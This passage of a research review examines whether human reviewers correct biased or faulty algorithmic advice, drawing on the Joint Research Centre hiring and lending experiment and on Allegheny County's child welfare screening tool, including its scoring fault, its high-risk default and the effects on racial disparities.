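Even this small influence passed on discrimination. Without AI, professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman over an otherwise similar man in about 54% of pairs. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. Gaudeul and colleagues report that with the generic AI, it turned into discrimination against women, and discrimination against Italians also appeared.

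The longer report is more cautious about the gender result. In its main analysis, both versions of the AI reduced the existing preference for women, and the clearest reversal was among male professionals, who went from favouring women to favouring men. The AI's grades for gender had only a marginal effect on choices. Its grades for nationality had a clearer effect, although the generic AI gave nationality much less weight. Perhaps people were more suspicious of a double minus next to "Female" than of a single minus next to "Italian".

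Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They had read an explanation of which one they were using, but this made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it or how fair they later said it was. The warning seems to have had as little effect as Skitka's instruction to verify.

The experiment also helps answer the question study 2 left open, which is whether advice makes people act more on their prejudices. If it does, people's own preferences should affect their choices more when an AI advises them. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, and found that these preferences affected choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

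They nevertheless conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. Both statements can be true. Suppose one manager chooses the man in 45% of mixed pairs and another in 55%, and an AI that favours men raises both figures by five percentage points. The second manager now agrees with the AI more often, 60% against 50%, but the AI changed both managers' choices by the same amount. Agreement rates can therefore suggest selective adherence when people simply have different prejudices and the advice shifts everyone's choices equally.

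However, the generic AI influenced men's choices about gender more than women's, which looks more like selective adherence. The longer report is inconsistent about nationality. According to one passage, the change was greater among Italian professionals, but according to another, the AI influenced Germans more.

The researchers have described their result in different ways. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the team at the Joint Research Centre behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and the conference paper concludes that they showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The team's later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stresses that oversight may perpetuate discrimination. These descriptions are compatible because the reviewers often overruled the software, but no more often when it was unfair, so their disagreement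 gave applicants little protection.

### What the overseers said

After the experiment, participants rated how much they had relied on the AI. Their ratings were not significantly related to how often they had followed it. Those who said fairness mattered to them followed the AI no differently from those who put performance first.

The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers and held workshops with some of them. Interviewees generally liked using software to process data but were reluctant to let it guide decisions about people. They thought they could weigh an applicant's circumstances as a whole, while the AI only added up separate characteristics. In fact, the AI could consider combinations of characteristics, and the researchers note that people may be worse at this than the software. Interviewees' complaints about missing information, such as a CV or the reason for a loan, were more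 justified.

When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, interviewees tended to side with the employer. The experiment contained a similar conflict, because lenders would have earned about five points more per loan by always following the generic AI than by always following the fair one. One interviewee in finance said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people" and found the biased recommendation understandable from a statistical point of view. Training people who think this way to spot automation bias would not address the problem, because they have not simply failed to notice that a recommendation is discriminatory.

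They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but their responses suggest why reviewers might not act as a check on discrimination even when paying attention.

### Why these results differ from the cockpit and the clinic

The students in Skitka's study followed 65% of wrong prompts, and the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues got only a fifth of the misleading cases right. Part of the gap between these results and those of the Dutch and Joint Research Centre studies comes from what each study measured. The Dutch studies compared two sources of advice, and the Joint Research Centre measured choices between applicants who were often hard to tell apart, so none of these studies produced a figure directly comparable with Skitka's 65%.

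The contrary evidence was also easier to use in the Dutch task. Skitka's students had to check a gauge while tracking a moving target, whereas participants in the Netherlands had one decision to make and a written evaluation in front of them, so they could hardly overlook it. The evaluation was also easier to interpret than a mammogram. That difference matters because radiologists have all the evidence on the screen too, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. Kazim and Tomlinson cite research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that even people with a single task defer more when the machine's output is hard to verify.

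The form of the advice may also matter. A cockpit prompt recommends an action that the pilot must take or refuse within seconds, while a predicted score is one consideration among several. In the Dutch and Joint Research Centre experiments, participants given AI advice saw a score or grade with every case, so neither experiment could test for omission errors.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc emphasise experience. Pilots and doctors use reliable automation every day, whereas many of their participants had seen little of what AI could do or had heard mainly about its failures. On this view, deference could grow as officials get used to the software. However, 55% of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often used decision-support software at work, and they still made little use of the AI in the experiment. They lacked evidence that this particular system worked, while the radiologists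 had seen ten correct ratings before the first wrong one.

Occupational expertise probably gives people the knowledge to catch mistakes, as the very experienced radiologists did in nearly half the misleading cases, but also confidence that the hiring and lending results did not justify. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) argues that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people will follow an algorithm too much or too little. Many people regard judging character as a human skill, so they are less inclined to follow an algorithm that predicts a teacher's performance.

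The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. No teacher lost a job, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals earned only about €6 for hiring and €4.40 for lending. Research that Kazim and Tomlinson review suggests that people check software more closely when a missed problem would be serious, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a finding that accountability to others reduces automation bias. Both might make real officials more careful than volunteers. But the same paper reports that time pressure increases overreliance. Officials may also fear being blamed if they dismiss a high-risk flag and later have to explain why, and none of these experiments reproduced that fear.

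### What courts should make of it

In judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. Kazim and Tomlinson ask how British courts should respond if an official has deferred too much to software. When they wrote, no court had applied the relevant principles to automation bias.

A 2012 review of 74 papers found automation bias in many fields, so it could well occur in public administration. But the Dutch studies show that a court can't presume it merely because an official used an automated system. The court has to look at the conditions, such as how much officials trust the system, how mentally demanding the task is, the consequences of an error, and whether the output fits a stereotype.

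Existing law offers several grounds for a challenge. An official who attends only to a risk score may have failed to take account of relevant considerations, though that ground is limited in scope. An official who automatically does what the software suggests may have "fettered" their discretion by giving up a judgement the law requires them to make. Relying on a score may also breach the duty of inquiry if the official never learned enough about the facts. If the authority designed the score for a different kind of decision, using it may mean considering something irrelevant or making an error of fact.

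These grounds concern officials who have a choice. If a statute requires officials to investigate every flag, they have no discretion to fetter when they open an investigation, and a claimant would have to challenge the rule or how the authority applied it.

Kazim and Tomlinson's most useful distinction is between cases that require proof of automation bias and cases that do not. If a caseworker ignored payslips the law required them to consider, the court can quash the decision without asking whether the software was the reason. This seems right, and it means many claimants need no psychological evidence. It also avoids the difficulty the Dutch results create, since blindly following a human expert could be just as unlawful.

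A claim is harder to prove when it depends on a pattern, such as officials refusing every applicant whom the software rates as high-risk. The claimant must then show that officials stopped exercising judgement, and few officials will admit to it. The Joint Research Centre's findings make the problem worse, because if professionals' accounts of how much they relied on an AI bear no relation to what they did, an official's sincere testimony that they weighed everything independently is weak evidence.

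Kazim and Tomlinson expect records of decisions to be more revealing, because they can show that officials hardly ever depart from the software's output. But officials who accept every flag may be right to do so if nearly all the flags are correct. A high override rate can also hide selective adherence. Suppose officials act on half of the adverse scores given to 900 people from the majority and on 80% of those given to 100 people from a minority. They override 47% of the scores overall, which looks like independent judgement, but they override only 20% of the minority's scores, compared with 50% of the majority's.

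Even with complete records, it may be unclear what the official should have decided. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on the EU's rules for human oversight, gives the example of hiring. A software provider may define fairness by a statistical measure, while European courts have relied more on context and intuition to decide what counts as discrimination. Without agreement on the correct decision, it is hard to prove that the software led someone to a wrong one.

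A claimant would therefore want records that show the score, the decision, the person's group and, if known, the outcome for each case. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that governments often don't collect such detailed data, or collect it but don't publish it.

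## Allegheny County: wrong risk scores and the screeners who saw them

The Dutch and Joint Research Centre experiments tested officials on invented cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault gave staff wrong risk scores for real families for more than a year.

The county's child welfare hotline takes reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. State law requires an investigation of some of them, such as those alleging sexual abuse or bodily injury. The rest mostly concern neglect, which can mean anything from inadequate housing to poor hygiene (Fortune, 2023). Staff decide whether to screen these other reports in, which sends a social worker to the home, or screen them out. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a risk score to help them decide.

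### How the tool works

The first version combined two models. One estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years if staff screened the report in. The other estimated how likely the child was to be reported again within two years if staff screened it out. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that they dropped the second model from the version introduced in late 2018 because repeated calls often came from custody disputes and because black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage. The current score predicts only removal.

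The software draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. The first version also used public benefits records. The second dropped those and added birth records and the allegation itself.

Scores run from 1 to 20, and each step covers 5% of the records used to build the model. Staff see one score per report, the highest for any child in it. If one child later enters care and another does not, the model's second version gives the child who enters care the higher score about 76% of the time (74% for black children and 77% for others). Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

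Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the path from call to decision. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, judges the risk and makes a recommendation. The caseworker runs the tool only after these steps, then passes the file to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. If the supervisor screens the report in, a social worker visits the family and may open a case. According to an older version of Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nobody outside call screening sees the score. An investigator therefore can't search a home more thoroughly because of a high score.

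For most scores, staff could decide as they thought best, so the arrangement resembled mandatory review. The next section covers the exception, a default towards investigation for the highest removal scores.

### The fault

Between August 2016 and December 2017, some database queries returned zero instead of the real value, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. As a result, screeners saw wrong scores for real children, which no ethics board would let researchers arrange. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova treated the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores.

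A fuller 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* counts the errors in 10,946 reports.

| Displayed score | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

More than three-quarters of the scores were wrong, but most were close to the correct figure. The 2022 version reports that 10% were off by more than five points, although that figure may refer only to the highest-risk reports. Some of the small differences came from changes to case information after the call rather than from faults, for example when staff identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator.

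Screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterward they chose more high-scoring reports and fewer low-scoring ones. Among reports showing the same score, however, the likelihood of an investigation varied with the correct score, so screeners were not simply following the display.

| Reports displaying a score of 11 to 15 | Staff screened in | Accepted for services once investigated |
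|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | almost 60% | more than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | around 30% | 15% |

Staff also investigated about 30% of the reports shown with the lowest scores, but very few of the reports whose correct scores were that low. The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff were clearly less likely to investigate reports with inflated scores only when the displayed score was among the highest.

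The 2022 version makes a stricter comparison, between reports with the same correct score, and adjusts for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. If screeners had deferred to the displayed score, a score that was too low would have reduced the odds.

### How much the screeners caught

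The researchers conclude that screeners used other information to make up for many of the errors. The screeners had heard the call or read notes on it, and they could look up the records in the county's data system, where they were still correct.

The screeners may still not have known that the scores were wrong. The researchers suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they hadn't. A screener who reads that a father has been jailed twice will worry about the report whether or not the software counted those stays.

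Results from before the tool was introduced support this reading. Screen-in rates already rose closely with the score when nobody could see it, with a correlation of 0.90 across its 20 values. After the tool was introduced, the correlation was 0.98. Much of the agreement between decisions and correct scores could therefore come from screeners judging reports as they always had. If so, it may be more accurate to say that screeners resisted wrong scores than that they corrected them. The distinction matters little for the families, because either way a wrong score did less damage than it would have if staff had followed it.

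A harder problem is that the researchers could partly predict the size of an error from other facts about the case, so the errors weren't random. Reports with scores that were too low also seem to have been riskier than their correct scores indicated. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of ending in services or a reopened case, compared with reports for which the same correct score was displayed.

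The study can't show what screeners would have done with the same reports if the scores had been correct. Suppose they investigated 60% of a group of reports with scores that were too low, but would have investigated 75% with the correct scores. The fault would then have caused omission errors in 15% of the group, and the comparison could still have looked reassuring. Nobody has been able to reproduce the fault, so the researchers couldn't check how staff treated similar reports before the tool existed. They also learned the outcome only for reports that staff screened in, which is the selective labels problem again. *Better Together?* (2025) avoided some of these difficulties in a Colorado trial by randomizing when staff saw a score.

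### What the score alone would have done

Cheng and colleagues examined what would have happened at the same hotline if decisions had been based on the score alone. They considered a policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, the range that the tool labels "high", and closing every other report. They used corrected scores, so the result reflects how the tool was designed to work.

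They first reported a gap between black and white children of 20 percentage points under this policy and 9 points in the workers' decisions. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran the study in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) and found much the same pattern.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) |
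|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The first row changes how to read the paper's title. Workers avoided the larger gap that the scores would have produced, but they hardly reduced the gap that existed before the tool.

The score-only policy would also have investigated more children, about 59% of the two groups together against 47%, which could explain part of the difference in the gaps. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* therefore holds the number of investigations constant. It finds that the score alone would have selected 66% of reports involving black children and 51% of others, while staff selected 62% and 53%. The gap is still larger with the score alone, at 15 points against 9, but that difference is six points instead of eleven.

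WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that county officials called the research "hypothetical" and objected that social workers can always override the tool. The officials are right that no family was investigated because of the score alone, so the 17.9-point gap doesn't measure harm the county did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the tool was never meant to decide alone. They made the comparison partly because critics fear that a county short of money might one day automate the decision. The comparison is also a reasonable way to find out what human review contributes, since a reviewer who sent every "high" score for investigation and closed everything else would produce exactly the hypothetical result.

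The cut-off of 15 has some basis in practice. Workers tended to read a high score as a recommendation to investigate, although county documents don't call it one. One caseworker wrongly believed that staff had to screen in every high-risk report.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because if children in one group are in greater danger, more of them may need an investigation. The study doesn't separate justified differences from unjustified ones. It also doesn't establish whether the screeners or the score alone was more accurate. A decision to investigate counted as right if the child entered care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close counted as right if neither happened. Before the data were corrected, the score alone was right in 51.0% of decisions and the screeners in 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4%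 for the score and 50.4% for the screeners, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

The measure is poor in any case. The original results for each range of scores imply that only about a fifth of the children had either outcome, so closing every report would have been "right" nearly 80% of the time.

### How workers explained their overrides

In July 2021 the researchers watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. The workers treated the score as one piece of information about a family. In one report, a friend alleged that a single mother was using drugs and neglecting her four children. The score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination of drugs, young children, dental problems and an earlier truancy report. One or two of these alone would not have been enough.

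In another case the score was 20. The family had used behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the caseworker had expected this to raise the score. But the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a home investigation would have achieved nothing.

Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public agencies and too low if they had used private services. Since black families in the county have more such public records on average, discounting those records would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant. Five caseworkers said they deliberately considered race because they thought people were quicker to report black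 families, often for poor reasons.

Some of these explanations were based on outdated beliefs about the software. One caseworker complained that the score left out the allegation, even one as grave as a father killing the mother in front of the children. That was true of the first version, but the second had included allegations for more than two years. Another said that being on welfare raised a family's score, although the second version no longer used benefits data. That worker may still have been partly right, because other records in the model could be more common among poor families. Screeners who override a score because they wrongly believe it leaves out a fact may count that fact twice.

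The interviews also took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and the Joint Research Centre found that accounts given in interviews can be unreliable. The Allegheny researchers had the advantage of watching people work, but they observed only 13.

Workers also focused on immediate concerns, such as whether there was food in the fridge or whether a child was alone with someone dangerous, while the model estimated the chance of removal over two years. Several thought removal was a poor indicator of maltreatment, because children also enter care after conflicts with their parents. Some overrides therefore don't imply that the score was wrong, since a child can have a high long-term risk of removal without needing a visit this week.

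### What helped them notice mistakes

Neither study varied the working conditions, so the evidence for what helped is circumstantial. Access to the call and the original records was probably essential.

But the radiologists misled by wrong ratings could see all the evidence too, so the kind of mistake may matter more than access to the evidence. A faint shadow on a mammogram is harder to interpret than a written record of an earlier investigation. Beck and colleagues also found that people catch obvious slips more easily than errors of understanding. Screeners may therefore be much better at making up for missing data than at noticing that a model gives a correct fact too much weight.

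Caseworkers also formed a view before they saw the score, as radiologists did in most of the screening studies. A supervisor then looked at the file, and colleagues often discussed doubtful reports across their cubicles. Staff therefore had several chances to catch mistakes, although one caseworker complained of having very little power over the final decision.

The tool didn't show reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, but the researchers think it might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records, because a summary saying that a parent had no earlier reports would have looked as if the records had already been checked.

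Finally, many of the screeners had learned the job before the county adopted the tool and knew how to judge a family from the raw records. Staff hired since August 2016 have always had a score to consult, and the researchers could not say whether they would make up for its errors as well as the earlier screeners did.

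## Allegheny County: investigation by default for high scores

When a report scores above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, Allegheny County's software shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number and sets the decision to screen in by default. A social worker then investigates unless a supervisor explicitly approves closing the report (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026).

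Since late 2018, a low-risk protocol has recommended closing reports that have low scores and involve no young children. It covered only about 4% of reports at first. Screeners can override this recommendation and investigate without a supervisor's approval, so they need approval only when they want to close a high-scoring family's report without investigating.

Hiding the number also makes an override harder to justify. A supervisor can't tell whether the family scored 18 or 20, and the tool gives no reasons for the score.

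### How often supervisors overrode the default

Early accounts called these reports "mandatory" or "auto" screen-ins, but supervisors closed many of them. A footnote in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) states that between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default in 61% of cases and overrode it in the other 39%.

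A later research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites an early study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the defaults, and adds that they still override them "regularly". The two figures may differ because they cover different periods or count cases differently, but both show that the rule was far from mandatory.

According to the same review, staff closed about one in four of the highest-risk reports before the county had the tool. Those reports are probably not comparable to the ones behind the 39%, so the difference between the two figures is weak evidence that the default made staff more lenient. Rittenhouse and colleagues applied one version of the score to reports from both periods and found that staff investigated more of the highest-scoring reports after the tool arrived.

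Screeners may sometimes agree with the tool because disagreeing takes more work. The county's review summarises interviews in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool and some were reluctant to do the extra work. This reluctance fits the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people made fewer corrections when each one took an extra step.

### The gap between black and white families

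Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, nearly all alleging neglect or similar risks. About half involved a black child, although black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population. Staff investigated 44% of the reports.

The researchers asked whether the gap between black and white children changed when the county introduced the tool in August 2016:

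effect on the gap = (black − white after the tool) − (black − white before it).

A report counted as black if it involved at least one black child, and as white if it involved white children but no black children.

| Outcome | Gap before the tool (points) | Reduction (points) | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports investigated | 10.9 | 3.3 | 31% |
| Reports investigated, comparing similar reports with the same score | 6.4 | 3.1 | 48% |
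| Reports investigated, scores of 18 to 20 only | 9.2 | 6.0 | 65% |
| Reports followed by a child's removal within three months | 3.5 | 1.7 | 48% |

The effect on investigations was largest among the scores that usually trigger the default, and the effect on removals was concentrated there too. This suggests that the default caused much of both effects. If supervisors never overrode it, every family above the threshold would be investigated, and the gap in investigation rates within that group would disappear.

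In the paper's unadjusted comparison, the share of reports that staff investigated fell by about 4.0 percentage points for black children and 0.7 points for white children. The overall racial gap therefore narrowed mainly because staff investigated a smaller share of reports about black children, even though the default favoured investigation for high scores.

The removal result is less certain. Investigators never see the score, so the tool can only affect removals by changing which families they visit. To rule out other causes, the researchers used a control group of abuse reports that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. They estimated a reduction of 1.7 points, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no change. A comparison without the control group gave a reduction of 1.9 points with a much smaller margin of error, but it can't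 separate the tool's effect from that of other reforms that affected removals.

### What the comparison assumes

A before-and-after comparison of this kind depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the gap between screening rates for black and white children would have stayed the same without the tool. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the two rates moved together before the tool was introduced.

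The evidence is reasonably good but messy. The quarterly figures vary widely, although the gap shows no steady trend before 2016. In the annual figures, the gap narrowed sharply in the year the tool arrived, then partly widened again. The reduction lasted among cases with the highest scores, which is another sign that the default of investigating mattered more than the score itself.

The county changed other rules when it introduced the tool. Staff previously had to make a preliminary home visit (a field screen) whenever a household included a child under seven. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lowered that age to four and gave call screeners a larger role in recommending decisions. If black and white households had children of different ages, the new visiting rule could have changed the gap by itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted for children's ages, but that doesn't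 fully solve the problem, because the importance of having a five-year-old in the house may have changed too.

They reply that any rival explanation would also have to account for the different effects at different scores. That is a fair point, and the visiting rule doesn't obviously explain why the gap narrowed most among scores of 18 to 20. Still, their score groups only roughly match the families to whom the default applied. They scored every report with the third version of the tool, while staff used earlier versions for most of the period, so some families in the top group never triggered the protocol. The scoring fault of 2016 and 2017 would have added to the mismatch.

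Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics consultancy. Their choices of periods, groups and measures therefore deserve closer scrutiny than usual, and independent replication would be valuable. Other researchers can ask the county for the data.

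The published effects are also smaller than some the county has quoted. Its 2024 review relied on an earlier draft, in which the tool removed 83% of the screening gap among the highest-risk reports. The figure in the published paper is 65%.

### Missed children and unnecessary investigations

Staff could narrow the racial gap by ignoring children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. A false negative was a report that staff closed, after which a child entered foster care within six months. A false positive was an investigation after which no child entered care within six months. An alternative definition of a false positive was an investigation that confirmed no allegation.

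| Per 1,000 reports | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child entered care | 30 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| Investigated, no child entered care | 428 | 412 | 370 | 356 |
| Investigated, no allegation confirmed | 248 | 202 | 217 | 178 |

All the rates fell for both groups. Staff missed fewer children who later entered care and carried out fewer investigations that led to no removal or confirmed nothing.

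The averages don't show the trade-off at the highest scores, from 18 to 20. In that range, staff missed fewer children but investigated more families from whom no child was removed. A default towards investigation should have that effect, because it catches some serious cases but also sends staff to more families. At lower scores, where most decisions had no default, unnecessary investigations fell and the rate of missed children barely changed.

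The researchers think the trade-off was worthwhile. A missed child in their data stayed in a home so bad that a court ordered the child's removal within months, while a family that kept its children may still have received useful services. They also see no reason why an unnecessary investigation should harm a high-scoring family more than a low-scoring one. Their judgement is plausible, but they did not measure the harms involved, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much an investigation harms or benefits families, or how this varies between them.

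The measures have problems too. A child left at home counts as missed only if the authorities later find out and act, so the true number of missed children could be higher. The results for confirmed allegations are especially hard to interpret. For abuse reports, which staff always investigate, the share with nothing confirmed rose from 76% to 87% for black children and from 79% to 88% for white children. The researchers find this reassuring because it means a general trend can't explain the improvement in neglect cases. But the rise also suggests that standards for confirming allegations, or the kinds of report coming in, were changing for reasons unrelated to the tool.

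To check whether differences in danger explained the racial gap, the researchers estimated how much of it remained between children equally likely to enter care if left at home. They could only give a range, because nobody knows what would have happened at home to the children who were investigated. The unexplained gap was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the tool and 6.2 to 7.2 points afterwards, so most of it remained.

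### Families on either side of the line

None of this shows how an investigation affects a family. Comparing investigated families with the rest wouldn't show it either, because staff choose to investigate the families who worry them most. Children in those families might have more injuries than other children even if every investigation did some good.

The default helps avoid this problem because it applies only to families above the threshold. In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025) used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing children just above the threshold with children just below it. Families close to the threshold have nearly the same predicted risk. If injuries drop abruptly there while the families' other characteristics change gradually, the default is the likely cause.

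Supervisors override the default and staff investigate many families below the line, so crossing it changes the decision for only some families. To find the effect of an investigation itself, researchers using this method divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in investigations:

effect of an investigation = change in injuries at the line / change in the share investigated at the line.

Suppose staff investigate 60% of families just below the line and 75% just above it, and the share of children with an injury is 0.9 percentage points lower just above it. The 15-percentage-point increase in investigations would have to account for the whole difference, which implies that injuries fall by 0.9 / 0.15 = 6 percentage points among children whose families were investigated only because they scored above the line.

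Rittenhouse and colleagues found that children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the report. The effects were similar for boys and girls, for black and white children, and across ages. Two advocates give the working paper's effect sizes. According to Independent Women's *Ignore progressives child welfare probes work* (2025), an opinion article in favour of investigations, investigated children were 33% less likely to have an injury-related claim on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, while check-ups with a paediatrician rose by 28% and immunisations by 30%. Williams (2025), a critic of child protection services, quotes the paper's estimate that investigations reduce the likelihood of an injury by 6 percentage points. Together, the two injury figures imply that investigations reduced the share of these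 children with such a claim within 60 days from about 18% to about 12%.

That is a large effect, but it seems to have been brief. According to the passages Williams quotes, the results fit best with improvements that last only for the 60 days after the report, which is also the time state law allows for an investigation. The researchers suggest that the benefit comes from parents taking more care while a social worker can visit unannounced and has the power to remove a child.

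The comparison measures the effect of opening an investigation, and most investigated families near the cutoff may have received few services or none. It therefore doesn't establish Williams's further conclusion that child protection services fail to prevent abuse.

Investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail, which the researchers interpret as a sign that investigators discover crime in the home. A parent's imprisonment could protect the child from a violent adult, take away a carer, or both. The researchers' analysis suggests that the better health results come from the investigation itself, not from removing a child or arresting a parent.

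### Which families the estimate describes

The result applies to children near the threshold whose investigation depended on which side of it they fell. It is weak evidence about families with a score of 5, or families whose reports were so alarming that staff would have investigated them anyway. It also can't show whether supervisors were right to override the default, because a family whose report they would have closed on either side of the threshold is not investigated and so does not affect the estimate.

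Independent Women uses the study to argue against New York City's policy of diverting more families from investigation to voluntary support. This argument goes beyond the evidence, because New York's policy would affect a different group of families and the study did not compare investigation with an offer of voluntary support.

Injury claims are also an imperfect measure because they only record injuries that are treated. A parent who feared the investigator might hide a minor injury instead of taking the child to a doctor, so claims could fall without children being any safer. The increase in check-ups is some evidence against this, since parents who avoided doctors altogether would have skipped those too. But a parent could attend a routine appointment to make a good impression and still avoid the emergency department after a fall.

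The method would also fail if screeners could move selected families across the score threshold. This is a real possibility in Allegheny. According to the county's review, staff reran the tool with slightly altered data, apparently to work out how it calculated scores rather than to change decisions. A few such cases would hardly matter, but routinely rerunning borderline scores would make families on either side of the threshold less alike.

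Even with these doubts, this is the closest evidence on what follow-up by default does to flagged people. Injury claims come from doctors and hospitals that probably don't know about the score, while outcomes such as case openings depend on the agency's own decisions. One of the study's researchers works for the county, but the two people who built the tool were not involved in the study.

### What the Stanford evaluations found

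The county also hired Stanford University to evaluate the tool. It decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, so Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince compared periods before and after the tool's introduction. Their first evaluation covered about 31,000 children reported before it and 34,000 afterwards.

According to the county's summary of that evaluation, the tool did not increase the overall rate of investigation. But the county investigated different families, and a larger share of the investigated children turned out to need help, meaning that they received services or were reported again within two months. Racial differences in how often the county opened cases narrowed, partly because it opened more cases for white children.

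According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), the tool and the accompanying rules may have slightly reduced the accuracy of staff decisions to close reports, measured by how many children avoided another report within 60 days. Most of the decline was among children aged four to six, the group that lost its automatic home visits, so the visiting rule is a more likely cause than the score.

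*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) evaluated a newer version of the tool. It compared roughly 20,000 children reported from October 2019 onwards with the 31,000 reported before the tool was introduced. The chance of an investigation rose by about two percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came from children under the high-risk protocol.

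But the share of investigated children whose cases the county accepted for services fell by eight percentage points. This raises doubts about the default, since investigators would be expected to find more problems in families with higher scores. The share also fell among abuse reports, which the tool didn't affect, so a general change in practice probably explains at least part of the decline. The effect on case openings was inconclusive in the county's own review.

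Later outcomes were better. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points after abuse reports. New reports also became slightly less common, both for children staff had investigated and for those whose reports they had closed. Racial gaps in decisions generally narrowed, while some gaps in later outcomes narrowed and others widened.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is a particular problem for measures based on new reports, because teachers saw fewer children while schools were closed. The researchers adjusted for the period after mid-March 2020, but no adjustment can recover the reports that teachers would have made.

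### The criticisms

Many critics argue that such tools reproduce discrimination. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, summarises their argument that if poor and black families have had more contact with public agencies, a model trained on those agencies' records will rate them as riskier, and officials can then present the result as neutral. In Allegheny, reports about black children tend to get higher scores, so investigating high-scoring reports by default affects more black families.

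Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the fair comparison is with what staff did before. Both sides can be right, because a default can narrow the gap between families with similar scores while widening the gap overall. Suppose 30% of reports about black children and 20% of reports about white children score above the threshold. Staff investigate 70% of the high-scoring reports about black children and 60% of those about white children. For lower-scoring reports, the rates are 45% and 40%. Overall, staff investigate 52.5% of reports about black children and 44% of those about white children, a gap of 8.5 points. If they then investigate every report above the threshold and change nothing else, the gap among high-scoring reports disappears, but the overall gap grows to 9.5 points.

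The overall gap also shrank in Allegheny, so the critics' prediction did not come true there during the years studied. But this outcome depended on supervisors' overrides and on what staff did with lower scores, so a stricter default could have a different result.

Some of the county's caseworkers thought people were quicker to report black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that a screening tool can't correct differences in reporting. Such reports also enter the records used to calculate the score.

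A second objection is that the model predicts removals, which a court decides on the agency's advice, so the score may partly measure how the system treats certain families. The county answers that a judge orders removal only when the safety problems are serious. Eiermann mentions early tests in which such models also predicted injury-related medical visits among high-risk children, which suggests that the scores capture some real danger. They could still overstate that danger for families whom courts treat more harshly.

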